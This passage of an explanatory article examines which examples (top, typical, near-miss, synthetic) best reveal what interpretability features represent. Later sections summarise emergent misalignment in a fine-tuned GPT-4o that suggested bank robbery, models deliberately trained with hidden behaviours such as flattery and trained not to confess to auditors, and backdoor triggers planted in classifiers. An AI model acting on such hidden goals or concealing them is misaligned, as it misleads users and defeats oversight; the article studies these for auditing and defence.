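| "It was my fault, and I will pay for the repair." | Apology |
| "Add the eggs and stir until smooth." | None of these |

One well-chosen passage is enough for each label, but random silent passages are mostly like the recipe. If 2% of silent passages are polite and 0.1% express regret, a random sample of ten has an 18% chance of including a polite one and a 1% chance of including one that expresses regret.

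Nine apologies in a row don't count against "polite text" if they are the feature's top examples, because top examples aren't a random sample. A feature that responds to all polite text, and most strongly to effusive apologies, would produce nine apologies every time. They would count against "polite text" if they were drawn at random from the passages that activate the feature. If a tenth of polite passages were apologies, nine random ones would all be apologies only once in a billion times.

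Another way to find revealing silent passages is to write new text from the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that the website Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts generated from that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to code in the programming language Dart, a much narrower category. Texts generated from another feature's label, "third-person singular verbs", didn't activate that feature either, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

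### Winston's near misses

Patrick Winston showed how a computer could learn from well-chosen negative examples in his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. His program described structures made of toy blocks as networks of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, explain how a teacher could give it the concept of an arch with four structures:

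| Structure | Teacher's answer | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A brick resting on two upright bricks | Arch | This is the starting description |
| The same, but the uprights touch | Not an arch | The uprights must not touch |
| The same, but the uprights don't support the top | Not an arch | The uprights must support the top |
| The first structure with a wedge on top | Arch | The top can be any prism |

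The second and third structures are near misses, examples that fall outside the concept because of a single difference. Winston explains in *Lecture 15*, from an MIT course, that a single difference lets the learner identify why the example fails. If a structure differed from an arch in three ways, there would be seven possible explanations, because any one of the differences or any combination of them could be the reason. In Winston's program, positive examples always widen the description and near misses always narrow it.

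The number of differences between two examples depends on how the learner describes them. A learner that recorded only the color of each brick could not tell the first two structures apart. McLure, Friedman and Forbus, in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, point out that early work needed a teacher who understood the learner's internal representations and chose the examples by hand. The program in their earlier paper, *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, looked for near misses among its stored examples and learned better with them.

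Researchers who study a feature don't know its concept in advance, but they can measure its response to any input, so they can find near misses by trial and error. If they delete "Unfortunately" from "Unfortunately, the 9:40 train will not run today" and the activation falls from 0.9 to 0, the feature can't be responding to trains or cancellations alone, since the sentence still mentions both.

### Comparing categories that are easy to confuse

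People also learn from contrasts between similar categories. In 2008, Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork taught students to recognize painters' styles. Students were better at identifying who painted new paintings when they had studied different artists' work in alternation than when they had studied each artist's paintings in a row, although most believed the opposite. In 2012, Sean Kang and Harold Pashler found that adding gaps between paintings by the same artist didn't help, but showing different artists' paintings side by side worked about as well as alternating them. The benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the artists rather than from spacing out the practice.

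Paulo Carvalho and Robert Goldstone found in 2014 that alternating between categories helped people learn categories that resembled each other, while seeing one category at a time worked better when even members of the same category had little in common. In the second case, the hard part is finding what the members share. A person who can't yet see a theme in a feature's top examples may therefore need more of them before silent examples become useful.

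Contrasting examples can also change how people feel about a system. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a program tries to recognize what people draw. Some users saw typical drawings of what they had been trying to draw, while others saw contrasting examples, which were similar drawings from different categories. When the program failed to recognize their drawing, users who saw typical examples felt they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Contrasting examples didn't always improve users' opinions, possibly because they exposed the program's limitations and surprised people.

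These results concern users' impressions, and the contrasting examples may have given people a more accurate view of a program that had just failed. Only a prediction test can show which examples better teach people what the program will do.

### Choosing between two similar photographs

Gu and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026, using the language model GPT-5.6-Terra in place of a person. The vision model represented the two photographs in each test pair as more alike than 99% of random pairs. One photograph was above the 85th percentile of activation, and the other activated the feature less than 15% as strongly as the first. The pairs were therefore near misses, with similar content but very different activation.

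The researchers used four collections of images and features from two vision models, with 5,000 pairs for each combination. The text explanation was one sentence, which GPT-5.6-Terra had written after seeing the top examples. These are the scores for features from the vision model DINOv3:

| Explanation | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
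| Top examples | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top and low-activation examples and edited images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

On the bird photographs, adding low-activation examples to the top examples raised the score by 6.7 percentage points. If the model guessed whenever it could not identify the answer, the share of answers it could identify rose from 33% to 46%. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points if the pairs are independent, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

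The gains were smaller on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of many kinds of objects and animals. Low-activation examples added 2.2 points for DINOv3 and 1.7 for the other vision model, SigLIP 2, raising its score from 71.8% to 73.5%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the broader categories make the right photograph easier to identify even without these examples. The low-activation examples may also rule out fewer labels. In a collection of birds, a photograph that doesn't activate the feature still shows a bird, so it rules out "bird" as a label. In ImageNet it might show a teapot, which doesn't rule out "bird".

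Low-activation images can also raise scores by helping people eliminate the wrong answer, as they did in earlier tests. That is harder here because the two test photographs look alike. A smaller experiment on 1,000 pairs of bird photographs gives better evidence that the low-activation examples improved the explanation itself. Text descriptions written from top examples alone scored 62.9%, and those written from both top and low-activation examples scored 67.3%. The descriptions contained no images to match with the test photographs, so the second set must have identified the features more accurately.

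*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses this approach to label neurons in image networks. For each top image, the method finds a similar image that activates the neuron only weakly. It then asks a model that can read images to name what the top images contain and the similar ones lack. The paper gives the same reason, which is that top images often share broad properties and lead to vague descriptions.

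### Editing one feature

The edited images come closer to Winston's method, because they change a photograph in one respect. Let *h* be the vision model's internal activity for one patch of the photograph, *z* the feature's activation there and *w* the feature's direction. The program replaces *h* with

*h* + (*γ* − 1) × *z* × *w*.

Setting *γ* to 0 removes the feature, and setting *γ* to 2 doubles it. Another network then turns the altered activity back into a picture.

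For one feature, the top and low-activation examples suggested pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggested that the feature represented color.

Adding edited images to top and low-activation examples raised the score by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of image collection and vision model. In the eighth, ImageNet with DINOv3, the score fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. That drop could be chance, but adding edited images to top examples alone lowered the score by 3.3 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The edits were also unreliable: when the researchers ran the edited images through the vision model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

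Gu and colleagues didn't report a score for the model when it was given no explanation. A model might beat 50% without one, for example by choosing the photograph with the more prominent bird. That wouldn't explain the differences between the kinds of explanation, but it would make all of them look better than they are. It's also unknown whether people would benefit as much as the language model did.

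### Hard negatives

In machine learning, a hard negative is an input that doesn't belong to a category but is easy to mistake for a member. One way to find hard negatives for a feature is to look for inputs on which it is silent while another feature with a similar direction fires. For the "apology" feature, the other feature might be one for thanks, which would fire on the passage about the flowers.

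*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses hard negatives to test explanations but not to write them. One language model writes a description of the feature. A second model uses that description to estimate how likely the feature is to fire on each of up to 50 activating passages, 50 random silent passages and 50 hard negatives. The score is the probability that the second model ranks an activating passage above a silent one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

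Descriptions that one of the two language models wrote for randomly chosen features had an average score across eight models of 0.79 with random silent passages and 0.68 with hard negatives. Using hard negatives thus removed about two fifths of their advantage over guessing. The descriptions were often right about the general subject but did not distinguish the feature from its neighbors.

The choice of negatives can also change the result of an experiment. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper's proposed change to SAE training raised the score for the most important features from 0.59 to 0.70 when the negatives were random silent passages, but the score with hard negatives stayed at about 0.62. When the two language models swapped roles, the score rose with both kinds of negatives.

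A hard negative can mislead people too. *DECODE* describes a problem called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to follow a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature fires instead. The "apology" feature might be silent on "my bad" only because the SAE has a separate feature for that phrase. A reader might conclude from this example that the model doesn't treat casual apologies as apologies. Checking which other features fire on the passage would help prevent this mistake.

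### When examples near a boundary help

The success of near misses need not conflict with Patil and colleagues' finding that people learned worst from lines close to the category boundary. Those lines were close to the boundary in length, the only property that mattered. A near miss differs from a member of the category only in the property that matters, but that difference can be obvious, such as whether two bricks touch.

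Patil's participants also had to remember each line after it disappeared. In Gu and colleagues' test, all the examples stayed available to the language model, and a display for people could show each activating example beside its silent counterpart. Winston recommends another way to save memory, where a teacher presents one example at a time and the learner updates a single description. Minsky and Papert warn that the wrong order can mislead such a learner, so clear examples of the concept should come first.

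Examples with borderline activations are more like Patil's lines. An SAE replaces negative values with zero, so a passage at 0 may have narrowly missed activating the feature. The model could treat "I'm sorry for your loss", at 0.2, almost the same as a passage at 0. Comparing the two would help someone who needs to know exactly where the feature starts to fire, but someone still working out what it responds to would learn more from a pair at 5 and 0.

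Near misses also work best when the boundary is free of noise. Winston's teacher never gives a wrong answer, so his program can safely infer a rule from one example. A feature's odd response is rarely due to chance, but absorption can create exceptions that look like noise to a person. If one in ten silent examples is such an exception, a rule based on a single near miss will be wrong 10% of the time. With three independent near misses that test the same difference, at least two will be exceptions only about 3% of the time.

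## Which examples expose a misaligned concept

A label can be wrong in several ways, and examples that reveal one kind of error can hide another. A feature may track something that usually accompanies the labeled thing, as when a "hummingbird" feature responds to bird feeders. It may respond to cases outside the label or miss cases within it. The invented "apology" feature does both, responding to notices about trains but not to plain admissions of fault. Or a feature may respond to unrelated things, like the cat-and-car neuron in Inception V1, while its label names only one of them.

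| Mismatch | Top examples | Typical examples | Borderline and negative examples | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion cue | Often the cue and the labeled thing together | Both together, and sometimes the cue alone | The labeled thing without the cue | The cue, perhaps alone |
| Covers too much | Often only clear cases of the label | Cases outside the label | How far the concept extends | An exaggerated clear case |
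| Covers too little | Cases that fit the label | Cases that fit the label | Cases of the label that the feature misses | An exaggerated case |
| Unrelated senses | Often only the strongest sense | Each sense, as often as it occurs | Senses that activate the feature weakly | Usually one sense per image |

If a feature covers less than its label suggests, the mismatch shows up only in inputs that don't activate it. People therefore have to start from the label and look for inputs that fit it but don't activate the feature, as in the tests of Neuronpedia's labels.

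Even a random sample can mislead when something else often appears alongside the concept. Suppose a feature responds to bird feeders, and 90% of the photographs that activate it also show a hummingbird. If nine of these photographs are chosen at random, there is a 39% chance that all nine show a hummingbird. They all show a feeder too, but someone who has already read the label "hummingbird" has little reason to consider the feeder.

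### Cues that image classifiers rely on

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for companion cues in all 1,000 ImageNet categories. For each category, they looked for directions in a classifier's internal activity along which the category's training photographs differed most. A person then examined ten directions per category, viewing for each one the five training photographs that scored highest, a synthetic image generated from plain gray, and heatmaps of the areas that mattered. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 categories remained.

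One cue was the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs. The top five photographs all came from the hummingbird category, so they couldn't show whether a feeder alone would be enough. The synthetic image showed a feeder and no hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues think real photographs are enough in principle to identify a cue, but they found the synthetic image very useful for judging how harmful the cue is.

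To confirm the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues searched other collections for real photographs that showed a cue without the labeled object. Four classifiers labeled pictures of empty feeders as hummingbirds, and did the same with pictures of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is one of the categories. The researchers kept only photographs that the classifiers got wrong, so these pictures show that a feeder can be enough to produce the hummingbird label, but not how often it is. Accuracy on the standard test photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the feeders there appear with hummingbirds.

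The synthetic images were legible because the classifier, like the network in L-WISE, had learned to withstand small misleading changes to pixels. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure would have produced meaningless noise. The result also depended on which directions people examined. An earlier search used the five most important neurons in each category and missed the feeder because several of those neurons had very similar top photographs.

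Top examples alone have also exposed cues that don't belong to the concept. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) collected the image patches that most activated each neuron of a classifier and used a second network to match the patches with words. Some neurons that contributed to the answer "ox" responded to Indian people, palm trees and carts, which often appear in photographs of oxen at work.

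Dreyer and colleagues tested this reading with computer-generated pictures that showed the cues but no ox. Real photographs of an ox received a higher "ox" score than pictures with only one cue more than 98% of the time. For pictures with all three cues, the figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for over half of these pictures. The cues therefore affected the classifier, but no single cue had nearly as much effect as an ox.

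They also audited a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. The image patches that most strongly activated its neurons included rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and red skin made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma, while rulers made it slightly more likely to. The researchers then switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer and added the cues to clean photographs. The classifier was almost as sensitive to the cues as before, and only retraining it on photographs with artificial cues reduced this sensitivity much. Switching off the neurons may have had little effect because other neurons also respond to the cues, but too weakly for the cues to appear among their top patches.

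With the 40 neurons off, a red tint still lowered accuracy on harmless spots by over 20%, even though red skin had looked like evidence that a spot was harmless. The tint may have changed how the spots looked, or the neurons' labels may have been incomplete.

### Cues that are hard to see in any example

Researchers sometimes start with a concept and train a detector to find it in a network's activity. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this for 148 concepts, using 50 photographs with each concept and 50 without it. They then collected photographs that a detector wrongly accepted, such as pictures without a horse that the "horse" detector flagged. They used these to train a second detector without any examples of the concept.

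The first detectors were right 81% of the time on average and the second ones 74%, when guessing would give 50%. The second detectors therefore achieved about three quarters of the first detectors' advantage over guessing without any examples of the concept. A detector can pass an ordinary accuracy test while relying heavily on the concept's surroundings.

For the concept "car", the top photographs and the synthetic images both contained roads and other scenery, which suggested that the detector was responding to more than the car. For "building", the detector gave a lot of weight to the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of open sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this with heatmaps and consider it hard to detect with other methods. Every photograph has corners, so a person could look at many top examples without suspecting that the detector relied on the corners.

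Pairs of images that differ in one respect can make such a cue stand out, as near misses do. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees an original image beside an altered version and decides whether the alteration is valid to train on. If erasing only a watermark changed the classifier's label from "ship" to something else, the pair would reveal that the classifier was relying on the watermark.

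### The argument for looking at extremes

All of these networks used concepts to recognize things, but a concept can also serve as a goal. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses based on what it has learned from people's choices. The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly.

People should inspect the highest-scoring examples first if two premises hold. The first is that a system optimizing for a score moves toward whatever scores highest, so the top of the scale determines what it will produce. The second is that the score, which is only a proxy for what people want, differs most from what they want at the top of the scale.

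Some arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A random response has an average error of 0. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of about 4.6, of which 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score.

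Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 20 points to its score but has nothing to do with quality. A system that takes the best of 1,000 responses will choose one with this phrase 63% of the time. Someone who reads 20 random responses has a 2% chance of seeing it, while someone who reads the top-scoring responses will probably notice it immediately.

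Each premise has limits. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behavior, so it may never produce the highest-scoring text. In that case, the relevant responses are the best-scoring ones the model can reach, which might be less strange than the overall maximum. A proxy can also be accurate on the highest-scoring text but wrong on other text.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The largest vocabularies have about 256,000 tokens. In one of the smaller models, the highest-scoring answers included "love", "wonder" and "hope", which would reassure anyone who looked only at the top. The lowest-scoring answers exposed a misaligned concept, because they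 included "blacks" along with "killers" and "Hitler".

Christian and colleagues found low scores across the models for references to several groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest this could be a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful content. A language model trained on such scores might learn to avoid mentioning these groups. The low scores need further testing, however, because a group of people is an odd answer to the question, and "pathologist" scored as badly as "blacks". The lowest-scoring answers pointed to a possible problem that the top answers would not have revealed, but they couldn't show what the model had learned.

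An exhaustive search was possible only because the answers were short. With 256,000 tokens, there are over 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a program that searches for high-scoring text, as other programs do for synthetic images. This method suits a concept that serves as a goal, because the language model may also produce text unlike anything in an existing dataset.

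### Detectors and senses that never reach the top

When nobody optimizes for a concept, most decisions depend on ordinary activations. For example, if a company uses a feature to detect and count apologies in its chatbot's messages, the count depends mostly on the many weak activations.

A second sense may never reach the top at all. If it accounts for 10% of a feature's activations but always ranks below the first sense, ten top examples won't include it, and neither will a hundred if the first sense fills those places. The chance that *n* random examples include it at least once is

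1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

where *p* is its share of the activations. For 10% and 20 examples, this is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88.

| Share of activations | 10 random examples | 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

A person needs about 3/*p* random examples to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare sense, where *p* is the sense's share of all examples. That is 30 examples for a 10% share and 3,000 for a 0.1% share. Random sampling is therefore good for finding common errors but not rare ones.

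These figures also assume that people recognize the second sense when they see it. If they overlook half of the odd examples, the chance of noticing a sense with a 10% share in 20 examples falls from 88% to 64%. If they notice every odd example but dismiss it as noise unless they see a second, the chance is 61%. The sample also has to come from the right collection of inputs, since the BERT neuron seemed to have a different meaning in each collection.

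Sampling by activation strength can help find rare senses. In the "apology" example, 8% of activations are between 2 and 8. If a hidden sense makes up 1% of all activations and lies entirely within this range, it accounts for one in eight activations there. Ten examples from the range will then include it 74% of the time, compared with 10% for ten examples from all activations. If the sense lies below 2, where most activations are, sampling separately from that range barely helps.

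Automated checks can also miss a meaning that appears only at lower activations. Dreyer and colleagues measure whether a neuron has several meanings by dividing the patches that activate it most into two groups and calculating how different the groups are. Their interpretability measures correlated well with people's judgments (above 0.74). But the people also judged examples that strongly activated the neurons, so this agreement doesn't show whether the measures detect meanings that appear only at lower activations.

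The same feature can be a detector for one purpose and a goal for another. If the company starts training its chatbot to raise the apology count, the chatbot may begin to apologize effusively for everything, and the top examples will become the best guide to how its behavior will change. Someone trying to get past a spam filter will instead look for messages that don't activate the filter's features, so the filter's developers would learn more from spam it misses than from spam it detects most strongly.

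### OpenAI's persona features

Training a language model on bad answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. After OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside the model.

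They first compared each feature's average activation before and after the harmful training, using prompts that tended to bring out the bad behavior, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity, and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers.

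Wang and colleagues interpreted the features only after that, mainly from top examples in web text and chat logs. The web passages that most activated the strongest feature were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In the chat logs, the feature activated strongly on prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. They named it the "toxic persona" feature.

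Steering supported this reading. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their bad behavior. However, steering shows what happens when a feature is strongly active, and the top examples are also cases of strong activation, so the two could agree even if the label didn't fit the feature's weaker activations.

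Under more ordinary conditions, the change in the feature's average activation over 44 prompts perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others that Wang and colleagues examined. The activation also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. These results support using the feature as a warning sign, whether or not "toxic persona" is the best name for it.

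Top examples alone might not have led anyone to all ten features. Two of the ten were described, based on their examples, as "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", neither of which sounds dangerous. The researchers noticed these features because of their effect on the model's behavior, and the examples gave little hint of that effect.

Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehavior, could reproduce it easily, and had versions of the model from just before and after a short period of training. They also tried the first step without the prompts that bring out bad behavior, ranking features only by how much they changed on the training data. The toxic persona and three features for sarcastic characters were still in the top 100. A person reading top examples for 100 features might have found them, but the researchers don't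 know how well the approach would work when nobody knows what to look for.

### Searching for hidden behavior in language models

Researchers test that harder situation by planting a problem in a model and seeing whether others can find it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditing games that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues introduced in 2025, where the goal is to uncover knowledge or behavior that a model acquired in training but doesn't reveal through ordinary prompting. Because the designers planted the secret, they can check whether an answer is right.

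In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for such tests. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained it not to confess. A language-model agent questioned each model, with or without extra tools, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%. This tool used another model to write many different openings for the audited model to continue, and did not use the audited model's internals. An SAE tool helped little on any type of model.

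The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the 50 most active features at each token. It then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme, because these probably reflected noise. This design may have made rarer behaviors harder to find, since general prompts might not trigger a behavior that appears only in certain situations, and the filter could remove a feature unrelated to its neighbors. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that even when tools surfaced useful evidence, the agent could fail to use it or distinguish it from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current model might do better.

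Karvonen and colleagues train a language model to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it, so an investigator doesn't have to choose which examples to read. In one game, the audited model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Their method found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The trained model's answers are still guesses that need checking.

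### Whether people notice a planted cue

In an audit, people have to notice a problem that nobody has described to them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with 200 people using dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on planted cues. Participants saw heatmaps, scores for named concepts, the training photographs that had most influenced an answer, or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier.

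When participants didn't know which cues to look for, none of the explanations helped them detect a faulty classifier. Even among participants who knew, only the concept scores helped, and only when the cues were visible. The influential photographs were real examples, but the researchers ranked them by their effect on a decision rather than by how strongly they activated a feature. Top or typical examples could therefore work better, but the result suggests that real examples alone are not enough to make people suspicious.

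Synthetic images have a mixed record too. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested caricatures, synthetic images that exaggerate what one layer of a network represents in a given photograph. Software measured how much caricatures from 24 altered classifiers differed from those from 12 normal ones. The caricatures revealed all six classifiers with a hidden trigger, but only one of the four that had learned to rely on a number printed in the corner of the image. They revealed none of the classifiers trained without one category or on photographs with blurred faces. The comparison used 50 ordinary test photographs, which lacked the printed numbers. People might also have noticed more or less than the software did.

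Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) came closest to directly comparing kinds of examples, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. One made the classifier more likely to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. Nine tools then produced pictures meant to reveal the triggers, and 1,000 people in ten groups tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Nine groups each saw pictures from a single tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine.

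No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time, though guessing would be right only 12.5% of the time. The best tools included two that made synthetic patches with an image generator and one that used patches of real photographs. People did best with pictures from all nine tools together, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Synthetic images of individual internal neurons helped less than synthetic images for the classifier's final answer, possibly because many of those neurons had little to do with the trigger.

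In this experiment, the program chose real patches that resembled synthetic ones and fooled the classifier when pasted into other photographs. These were not top examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether to use strong, typical or borderline inputs. Participants could also see the correct answer, which makes the task easier than suspecting a problem without a prompt.

No published experiment seems to compare how well top, typical, borderline and synthetic examples help people discover that a label is wrong. Classifiers with planted cues would make such an experiment possible. Each participant could see a feature's label with one kind of example and decide whether the label was right. Some labels would have to be correct, because the variety in typical examples might lead people to reject correct labels as well as wrong ones.
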